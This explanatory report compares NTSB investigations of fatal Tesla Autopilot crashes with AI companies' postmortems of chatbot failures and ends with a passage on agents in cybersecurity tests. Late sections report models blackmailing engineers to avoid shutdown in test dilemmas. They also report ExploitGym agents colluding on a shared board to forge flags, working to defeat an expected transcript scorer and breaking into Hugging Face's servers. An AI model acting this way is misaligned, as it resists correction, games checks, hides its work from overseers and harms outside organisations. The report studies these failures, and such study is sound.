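On 1 March 2019, at 6:17 a.m., a 2018 Model 3 was travelling south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck came out of a farm's driveway on the right, slowed but did not stop at the stop sign, and began to cross the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked or steered away, and the car hit the side of the semitrailer at 69 mph, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. As at Williston, the car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver, a 50-year-old man, died.

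The car was from a later generation than the one at Williston. Since October 2016, Tesla had been fitting hardware with different sensors and detection capabilities. The Board had published its Williston report almost 18 months before the crash. Yet Autopilot was again operating at high speed on a road with crossing traffic and did not respond to the side of a trailer.

This time the driver switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds before the impact, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for slightly less than the last eight seconds, Claims Journal (2019) reported from the Board's preliminary findings. A check that waits minutes before its first warning could not have helped in that time, and even the 15-second limit in the United Nations regulation would have been too long. Only a system that tracked the driver's eyes, or one that could not be switched on on that road, could have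 helped.

The investigators had data from the car as well as videos (Levin, 2019), but they again relied on Tesla to explain the software's behaviour. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that, by Tesla's analysis, Autopilot did not treat the truck as a threat because Tesla had designed it for limited-access highways, where crossing traffic is not an issue.

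That explanation is imprecise. Software might fail to treat a truck as a threat because it never detected the truck, detected it only intermittently, or tracked it properly but predicted that the car's and truck's paths would not cross. Each failure would need a different repair. The Board used the logs to tell these possibilities apart at Tempe, but its published summary of Delray Beach gives only the design limit.

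It discusses where Autopilot was allowed to operate at much greater length. The five-mile stretch of highway had about 34 intersections and private driveways, or roughly one every 780 feet, so a car going 69 mph would pass one about every eight seconds. If Autopilot could not handle crossing traffic, it was plainly unsuited to this road, but the driver could still turn it on.

As in Williston, the probable cause begins with the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. This time the Board also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify such limits, as the Board had recommended in H-17-38. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* described the report as another round of sparring between the two agencies.

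The Board could recommend this remedy without knowing why the software missed the truck. If Autopilot cannot be engaged on a road with driveways, it does not have to recognise the side of a trailer there. The driver would have had to steer for the last 10 seconds before the crash and would probably have been looking at the road, although people also drive into trucks without automation to distract them.

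## Mountain View: the car that steered towards a barrier

In the Mountain View, California, crash, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane, whereas in the other three Tesla crashes it failed to brake for a truck. At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a 2017 Model X south on US Highway 101. He was in a carpool lane that continues along the highway, and the lane to his left exited to another road. The two lanes separate around a gore area, a paved strip that traffic is not meant to enter and that ends at a concrete barrier.

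The car moved left into the gore area and hit the crash cushion at the end of the barrier at about 71 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The impact spun the car and tore off its front, and the car then hit two others. The Tesla's battery caught fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out, but he died in hospital.

### The last ten seconds

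The sequence below comes from the car's log. The Board presented it at a February 2020 public meeting, which Wagman (2020) covered in *Tesla crash*.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | Followed another vehicle about 83 feet ahead, with the cruise control set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 | Began steering left, about 560 feet from the crash cushion |
| About 5 | Lost the lane lines and began following lines to the left |
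| 3.9 | Stopped detecting a vehicle ahead and began speeding up from 61.9 mph, 375 feet from the cushion |
| 3.5 | Picked up a clear line on the right, when it was near the middle of the gore area |
| 0 | Hit the cushion at 70.8 mph |

The car sped up because, as in Culver City, the cruise control no longer detected the slower vehicle in front. The extra speed raised the energy of the impact by about 31%, since energy grows with the square of speed.

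In the last 3.5 seconds, Autosteer was keeping the car midway between the painted edges of the gore area, as if they were lane lines.

The car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Tesla had not designed its collision-avoidance systems to detect a crash cushion, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020).

A driver who was watching the road could have prevented the crash. Braking at 0.9 g, the figure used for the other Tesla crashes, could have stopped the car short of the cushion even if it had begun only 1.7 seconds before impact, about four seconds after the car began to steer left. Steering back into the lane would also have worked.

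Huang did neither. Data from his iPhone showed that a strategy game was active in the foreground during the trip, and the Board concluded that it had probably distracted him. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds.

However, Huang had satisfied the steering-wheel check for most of the trip. Wagman (2020) reported in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* that Autopilot was on for the final 18 minutes and 55 seconds, and that the car failed to detect his hands for 34.4% of that time. It detected them for the other two-thirds or so, compared with about 1% at Williston. The car gave him two visual alerts and one chime. Mountain View is stronger evidence against the check than Williston, because a driver could pass it most of the time with a game open on his phone.

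The Board could explain why the crash was so severe more fully than why the car steered as it did. A crash cushion is meant to crumple and absorb a car's energy, but an earlier crash had already crushed this one. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transportation department was slow to repair such equipment. The Nation Thailand reported the Board's finding that Huang would probably have survived if the state had repaired the cushion.

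### The same turn on 27 February

Huang's family told investigators that the car had often steered towards the gore area when he passed it in the left lane, and that he had to take control to stay in his lane. He had complained about the problem to his wife and his brother before the crash.

Investigators reviewed 15 days of the car's earlier logs, concentrating on Huang's drives to work, and found one similar event. At about 9:31 a.m. on 27 February 2018, with Autopilot on and Huang's hands on the wheel, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards the gore area. Two seconds later, the log recorded a 1.3-degree correction away from it. According to The Nation Thailand, investigators said Huang had caught the error in time.

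One logged event supports the family's account without relying on anyone's memory, though it does not confirm that this happened "many times". It also means the turn on the day of the crash was probably not a random glitch.

### No exact cause for the steering

The Board's statement of probable cause begins with the car steering into the gore area "due to system limitations". The Board attributed these limitations to the software that processed the camera images, which could not reliably keep the car in the correct lane. But its staff said at the February 2020 meeting that they could not pinpoint why the car had steered left, Wagman reported, citing the Associated Press. They said the likely cause was a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunlight affecting the cameras, and the vehicle ahead.

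All three are plausible. Faded lines are harder to detect, and glare can hide them altogether. The Tesla was 83 feet behind the vehicle in front, only 0.9 seconds at 62 mph, so that vehicle could have hidden the markings further ahead just where the lanes divided.

The February event might have helped to separate these possibilities. If the car made the same mistake on different days, something fixed about the place, such as its markings or layout, probably mattered. Traffic changes from day to day, and the sun was in a different position on the two dates. The clocks went forward between them, so 9:31 a.m. in February was about an hour later by the sun than 9:27 a.m. in late March. A more direct test would have been to drive a car with the same software past the spot before and after repainting the lines.

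Autosteer began turning the car left 5.9 seconds before impact, but the software tracked a line on each side until about 5 seconds before impact. If those times are accurate, losing the lines cannot have started the turn. The software may already have been tracking one edge of the gore area as the edge of the car's lane, in which case it would still have had two lines.

The Board could say which way the car steered at Mountain View and which lines it followed, but not why the software chose those lines or what change would have kept the car in its lane. In the Tempe investigation, it could give the software's label and predicted path for the pedestrian at each moment, and the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever the label changed.

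Tesla's later updates fit the Board's suspicion about the lane lines but do not confirm it. According to Wagman, a new vision system called Hydranet was meant to recognise faded markings better and predict the lane more accurately. But the same update also changed how the software judged depth, detected vehicles and matched camera images with radar, so better performance at Mountain View would not have shown which change was responsible.

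Another update let the car brake for some unknown objects in its path using the cameras alone, with up to 2.5 seconds' warning. The crash car was about 250 feet from the cushion 2.5 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in about 160 feet at 0.9 g. In principle, the feature could have prevented the crash even without better steering, though its stated purpose was mainly to alert the driver and make a high-speed impact less severe.

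Tesla also shortened the delay before warning a driver whose hands were off the wheel, to 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. Even these delays would have been too long for Huang, whose hands had been off the wheel for only about six seconds. However, the new software gave earlier warnings if it lost track of the lane, which might have alerted him in time.

### Tesla's removal from the investigation

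Tesla began the investigation as a party. Its representative signed an agreement not to release information about the crash, but the company then published some crash data. On 6 April 2018, Sumwalt phoned Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and warned him that the Board usually removes parties that break this agreement. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay, according to Sumwalt's letter confirming Tesla's removal (NTSB, 2018).

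Four days later Tesla issued another statement without consulting the Board. The company said the crash could have happened only if Huang "was not paying attention to the road". It also said he had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that spot but had still used it there. Sumwalt objected that the statement was incomplete and that it speculated about the cause. On 11 April he told Musk by phone that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation. Musk apparently hung up on him, since Sumwalt later remarked that Uber's chief executive "did not hang up on me".

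Tesla said it had withdrawn from the investigation. It accused the Board of caring more about headlines than safety, and said it had wanted to correct misleading claims about Autopilot. Musk had already argued on Twitter that Tesla releases crash data affecting public safety immediately because waiting would be unsafe, and that NHTSA regulates cars while the Board only advises (Fortune, 2018). According to *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018), the company announced its withdrawal to pre-empt the Board's plan to remove it.

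Musk's argument for releasing information quickly has some merit, because other owners were using Autopilot during the 23 months the Board took to determine the probable cause. But in its April statement, Tesla did not warn those owners that the car might steer towards a barrier. It used Huang's complaints as evidence against him, although they were also evidence that Autopilot had a recurring fault.

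The Express Tribune (2018) reported that the removal meant Tesla might not see some of the investigators' information before publication, but left the company free to defend Autopilot in public. The removal probably does not explain why the Board never found out why the car steered towards the barrier, since the Board still had the car's logs and Tesla later told investigators about its software changes. The Board and Tesla also continued to work together on the Culver City crash and a battery fire in another Tesla.

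### Spring, Texas: who was driving

People with no product to defend can also offer early explanations of a crash. On 17 April 2021, a Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing both men inside. A local police official told reporters that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and many news outlets treated the crash as a failure of Autopilot.

The Board's evidence contradicted this. A home security camera had filmed the car's owner getting into the driver's seat, and the damage to the steering wheel suggested someone had been sitting behind it. Investigators recovered data from the car's fire-damaged crash recorder showing that both front seat belts had been fastened and that someone had pressed the accelerator almost to the floor in the last five seconds. In 2023 the Board attributed the crash to the driver's speed and loss of control, due to alcohol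 combined with sedating antihistamines.

Investigators at Mountain View already knew that Autopilot was steering and needed to find out why it had steered towards the barrier. An ordinary crash recorder could not have shown them that, although one was enough at Spring, where the main question was whether a person had been driving.

Tesla crashes still often become public before anyone has established what the software was doing. In June 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. By then, NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special crash investigations into Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

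### Tesla and the driver monitoring recommendation

By 2019 Tesla had not answered H-17-42, the Board's recommendation on driver monitoring. Tesla told Consumer Reports (2019) that its existing system repeatedly reminded drivers to stay attentive and stopped them from using Autopilot if they ignored the warnings. Jake Fisher, who directed the organisation's car tests, had a low opinion of the steering-wheel check, as did the Board.

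After Mountain View, the Board repeated the recommendation to all six carmakers. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, and to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. In its March 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB rated five carmakers' responses to H-17-42 acceptable and one unacceptable. It did not name the sixth company, which was very probably Tesla, the only one that had not replied in 2019.

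NHTSA began a new Autopilot inquiry in August 2021, starting with 11 crashes involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles, the same type of crash as in Culver City, and later broadened it. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, some because it had too little data and others because another driver was at fault or Autopilot had not been in use. The agency's more detailed count shows that the 489 also included 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. The agency sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

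| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None |
| The driver unintentionally switched off Autosteer, and the car left the road | 111 | None |

The best evidence about attention comes from the first group. For 109 of those crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. Where the agency could measure the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In one of the fatal crashes, in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a turning truck, as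 had happened at Williston seven years earlier.

The third group had more to do with how the controls worked. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so a driver who did not notice would be in a car that kept its speed but no longer steered itself. NHTSA found that other companies' systems let the driver steer and then resumed steering on their own. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use so freely.

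These counts do not show how often Autopilot crashes compared with a human driver. Tesla has long said that its customers crash less often when using it. NHTSA pointed out that Tesla mostly learns of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The NTSB reported that an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of Nissan and BMW cars found no lower crash rate in those with partial automation than in those without it. That study did not include Teslas, so it does not refute Tesla's claim.

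### The 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It accepted in its filing that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The Board had criticised those controls more than six years earlier.

The remedy was a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and show drivers more clearly whether Autosteer was on. By January 2026, it had reached 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

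On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed its inquiry, it opened another into whether the update was enough. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency had found 20 crashes in updated cars, and part of the remedy worked only if the owner turned it on, and the owner could easily turn it off again. Even a good remedy would leave some crashes, so 20 among two million cars do not show that the update failed.

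Tesla had by this time added a camera inside the car to watch the driver. When NHTSA covered the camera, it found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Any improvement in that timing therefore seems to have depended on the camera having a clear view.

### What Ford's driver camera missed

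Camera monitoring can also be wrong about a driver, even when the camera has a clear view. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, used a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head, which was much closer to what the Board had wanted in 2017. BlueCruise was on in both fatal 2024 Ford crashes that the Board investigated, in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

In San Antonio, the driver spent most of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's software gave a warning only after a driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore classified him as attentive, although the Board estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

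Euro NCAP's standard would have handled this better. It requires a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and the count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

In Philadelphia, the camera's software recorded the driver as looking through the windshield. An image taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software recorded him as looking at the road every time, because the camera captured his eyes but not the phone. The driver had also been drinking and was speeding, so a better camera might not have prevented this crash.

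The Board traced one monitoring failure to a timing rule and the other to where Ford had mounted the camera. It also found that, to avoid false alarms, Ford had designed the cruise control not to brake above 65 mph for vehicles it had never detected moving. Both cars were going faster than that, which helps explain why neither slowed down. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. The AEB had no such cut-off, but it required high confidence from the camera and radar together before it would brake.

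Shepardson reported that Jennifer Homendy, by then the Board's chair, said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. The Board asked Ford to make its system add up short glances away from the road and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone. In recommendation H-26-4, it asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with partial automation, replacing the requests for monitoring standards it had made after Mountain View. SAE International had never replied to its part of those requests, and NHTSA had done research but had not issued a standard. The European Union has required systems that warn distracted drivers in all new vehicles since July 2026.

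In the United States, the question was still open in September 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos cannot show how common this is, and some could be staged. Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked. More than two years earlier, the agency had reported its own test with the camera blocked.

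NHTSA was also investigating Full Self-Driving, which still requires the driver's full attention. One inquiry covered 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, along with several crashes. The other, which NHTSA had escalated in March, covered 3.2 million cars and concerned whether the system could detect problems and warn drivers when visibility was poor.

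## What AI companies' own reports on language-model failures explain

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training on examples and ratings turns it into a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok.

In Uber's car, a learned component probably chose the label, and written rules controlled the braking. In a chatbot, the learned component largely determines what the system writes, so a report on a chatbot most needs to explain how that component produced its output, the kind of step that the Board left unexplained at Tempe. Ordinary software still sends each request to a server, adds the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and picks each word from the probabilities that the model calculates.

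In every case below, the company that made the model also investigated the failure and decided what evidence to publish, though outside groups have examined some failures of AI agents.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

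OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin", but in a note with the same title as the second (Willison, 2025), he compared the second post to a good postmortem of a service outage.

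The longer account describes how OpenAI trains its updates with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

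Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. Each new signal gets 15% of the total weight, and the primary signal keeps the rest. With one new signal, the honest answer is still ahead:

(0.85 × 0.1) − (0.15 × 0.3) = 0.04

With both, it falls behind:

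(0.70 × 0.1) − (0.30 × 0.3) = −0.02

Engineers who tested the two signals separately would have approved both.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it only lists possible causes. The company did not publish the real weights or scores, and it reported no experiment that isolated a single change. It could have retrained the update without the thumbs signal and counted the flattering answers. If the changes did harm only in combination, it would have needed more runs. The three changes it named can be present or absent in eight combinations, and OpenAI said there were others.

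OpenAI was more specific about why it missed the problem. The model did well on its standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Such trials counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will probably score as an improvement in a trial that counts their ratings.

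Outsiders could see the model's answers, which users had been posting for days, but not the reward signals or the training data. The only fix OpenAI reported for the model itself was to go back to the previous version, which removed the fault without showing which change had caused it. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before future launches.

### Anthropic's three server faults

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults, which McAllister (2025) described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*.

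| Fault | Introduced | Models affected | Share of requests | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing rules, 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not given | Change reversed, 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given | Change reversed, 4 September |

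The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If a user's first message was misrouted, the next one probably would be too. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

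The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters might appear in an English answer.

The compiler fault involved the step that chooses the next token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token. The surrounding software keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%, then picks one at random. Finding the most likely tokens is slow because the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used an approximate method to save time.

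In December 2024 its engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps into a more precise 32-bit format. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4010. A later step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses 16-bit figures, in which 0.4010 becomes 0.4004, so it drops the most likely token.

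The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had been hiding a worse fault. The approximate method returned completely wrong results for some model configurations and some batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a chip processes together). Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which was by then fast enough to use.

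This explanation reaches the mechanism level because it identifies the component, what happened to the token, and which change removes the fault. The engineers also wrote a short program that reproduced the error and sent it to the compiler's developers. The program gave the right answer on an ordinary processor, so it provided a direct way to test a repair. The engineers could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

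Anthropic could explain this much because the faults were in software that people had written, and the model itself had not changed. But the explanation of the routing fault is incomplete, because McAllister does not say why a server set up for very long inputs should give worse answers to short ones.

Outsiders saw more here than in the OpenAI case. Anthropic kept a public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and its postmortem included some of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports an objection that this code made possible. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, objected that Anthropic's test for the compiler error only printed its results, whereas a proper unit test would have checked them automatically. But the shares of affected requests came from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders could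 not check.

Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after another round of complaints. One of the three causes it describes resembles Uber's discarded tracking history. To save time and money, Anthropic meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept editing code without the record of why it had made its earlier changes, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test.

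Another cause was a new instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effects, an experiment called an ablation, and found that this instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both models it tested. OpenAI did not report this kind of experiment in 2025, though deleting a line from a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model. The ablation showed that the instruction made the model write worse code, but not why.

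### xAI and the instructions to Grok

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI blamed an update from the night before that had been live for 16 hours. The company said the update had accidentally brought back old instructions, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

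xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and blamed three passages. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user above its "core values", and to echo any hate speech already in the thread.

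If the ablations were sound, they identify the input that triggered the failure. But the statement gives no results, such as how often Grok produced hate speech with and without each line. Engadget also reported that Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting, and the explanation fits those posts less well.

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported. This is true in the sense that the company had changed the instructions and not the model. But none of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a person could follow all of them without praising a dictator. The step from "be blunt and match the tone" to "MechaHitler" took place inside the model, and it must have depended on Grok's training. Running the same instructions on other models would have shown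 how much. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thought that the training and the material Grok collects had probably both played a part.

Outsiders had better evidence than usual, because Grok's posts were public and xAI published some of its instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Over the holiday weekend before the failure, xAI had added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. It removed the line on the night of 8 July, according to GitHub records cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. That line was not one of the three xAI blamed. A week later, the company brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed such answers, The Decoder reported. By then xAI had also rebuilt the code around the model, so outsiders could not tell from Grok's later behaviour how much the published line had contributed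 to the failure.

xAI said it had removed the old code, and it published the new system prompt. It did not report feeding the posts of 8 July to the repaired system to see how Grok would now answer them.

The episode also affected xAI's next model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" jokes and gave that as its name. xAI changed the prompts again, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *xAI* (2025).

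### The goblins in ChatGPT

In 2026 two companies traced odd behaviour further back, to training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI first looked at where the words occurred. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins at almost 80 times the rate of other ChatGPT responses. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of the excess.

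The investigators then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks later training spread the creature words further because it reused some of the model's own answers as examples. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins.

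This explanation goes further than the 2025 report on flattery, because OpenAI identified a specific reward signal and measured its bias towards goblins. OpenAI did not explain why a signal meant to encourage a nerdy style had that bias. If the scores came from another neural network, as is common, then the explanation traces the language model's behaviour to a second learned model whose behaviour is also unexplained.

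OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The drop shows how much the personality contributed, but it does not test the changes OpenAI made to training, which were removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. This fits the explanation that the habit had spread through the training examples. As a temporary measure, OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention them. It also published a command that runs Codex without that instruction, so outsiders could check for the habit, though they could not inspect the reward or the training data.

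### Answers in Russian to questions in English

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered an English message in Russian, Arabic or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a network calculates as it turns input into output.

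Their method uses two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to recover the activation's numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the recovered numbers as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The method recovers 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some of them contain false details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them in other ways.

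In one case, a user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, which supports the descriptions. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model began to write in it. The descriptions suggested that the model had treated the user as a non-native English speaker.

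This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty pairs in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. These pairs could explain the failure, because a model trained on them would do better if it could guess the original language from odd phrasing or other traces of translation. It would then make the same guess about some people who were just writing in English.

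Of the reports discussed here, this one comes closest to explaining the mechanism behind a learned behaviour. It connects a fault in the data to a state inside the model, and that state to the answer. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the cues that misled the model only as subtle and spurious, and the written descriptions of activations are themselves the output of a neural network. Anthropic says in a shorter summary that the faulty data "caused this", but the paper's introduction does not mention retraining the model with the pairs corrected, which would test that claim directly. Outsiders can use the researchers' released code to try the method on open models, but they cannot try it on the early version of Opus 4.6.

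### Testing a repair for blackmail

In another case, Anthropic did test whether new training fixed an earlier failure. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic then wrote training stories in which AI characters in similar situations refuse to do such things and explain why. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test for this behaviour.

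A zero score is good evidence that the models no longer behave this way in the test, but weaker evidence about other situations, because the training stories resemble the test. It also does not show what in the earlier training led to blackmail, since new examples can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause.

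## What outside investigators found about AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, so that it can work through a long task without a person. In July 2026, agents attacked real organisations and people during two cybersecurity tests, one run by OpenAI and the other by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. People from outside the company that built the model examined each incident, which makes these examinations the closest counterparts to an NTSB investigation.

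### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructed what happened. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them started leaving messages in a software store that all the agents could reach, and others soon replied. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw.

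The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. Agents obtained working credentials for the site on 10 July and were running their own code on its servers by the next afternoon. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. In all, about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

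### What OpenAI let METR see

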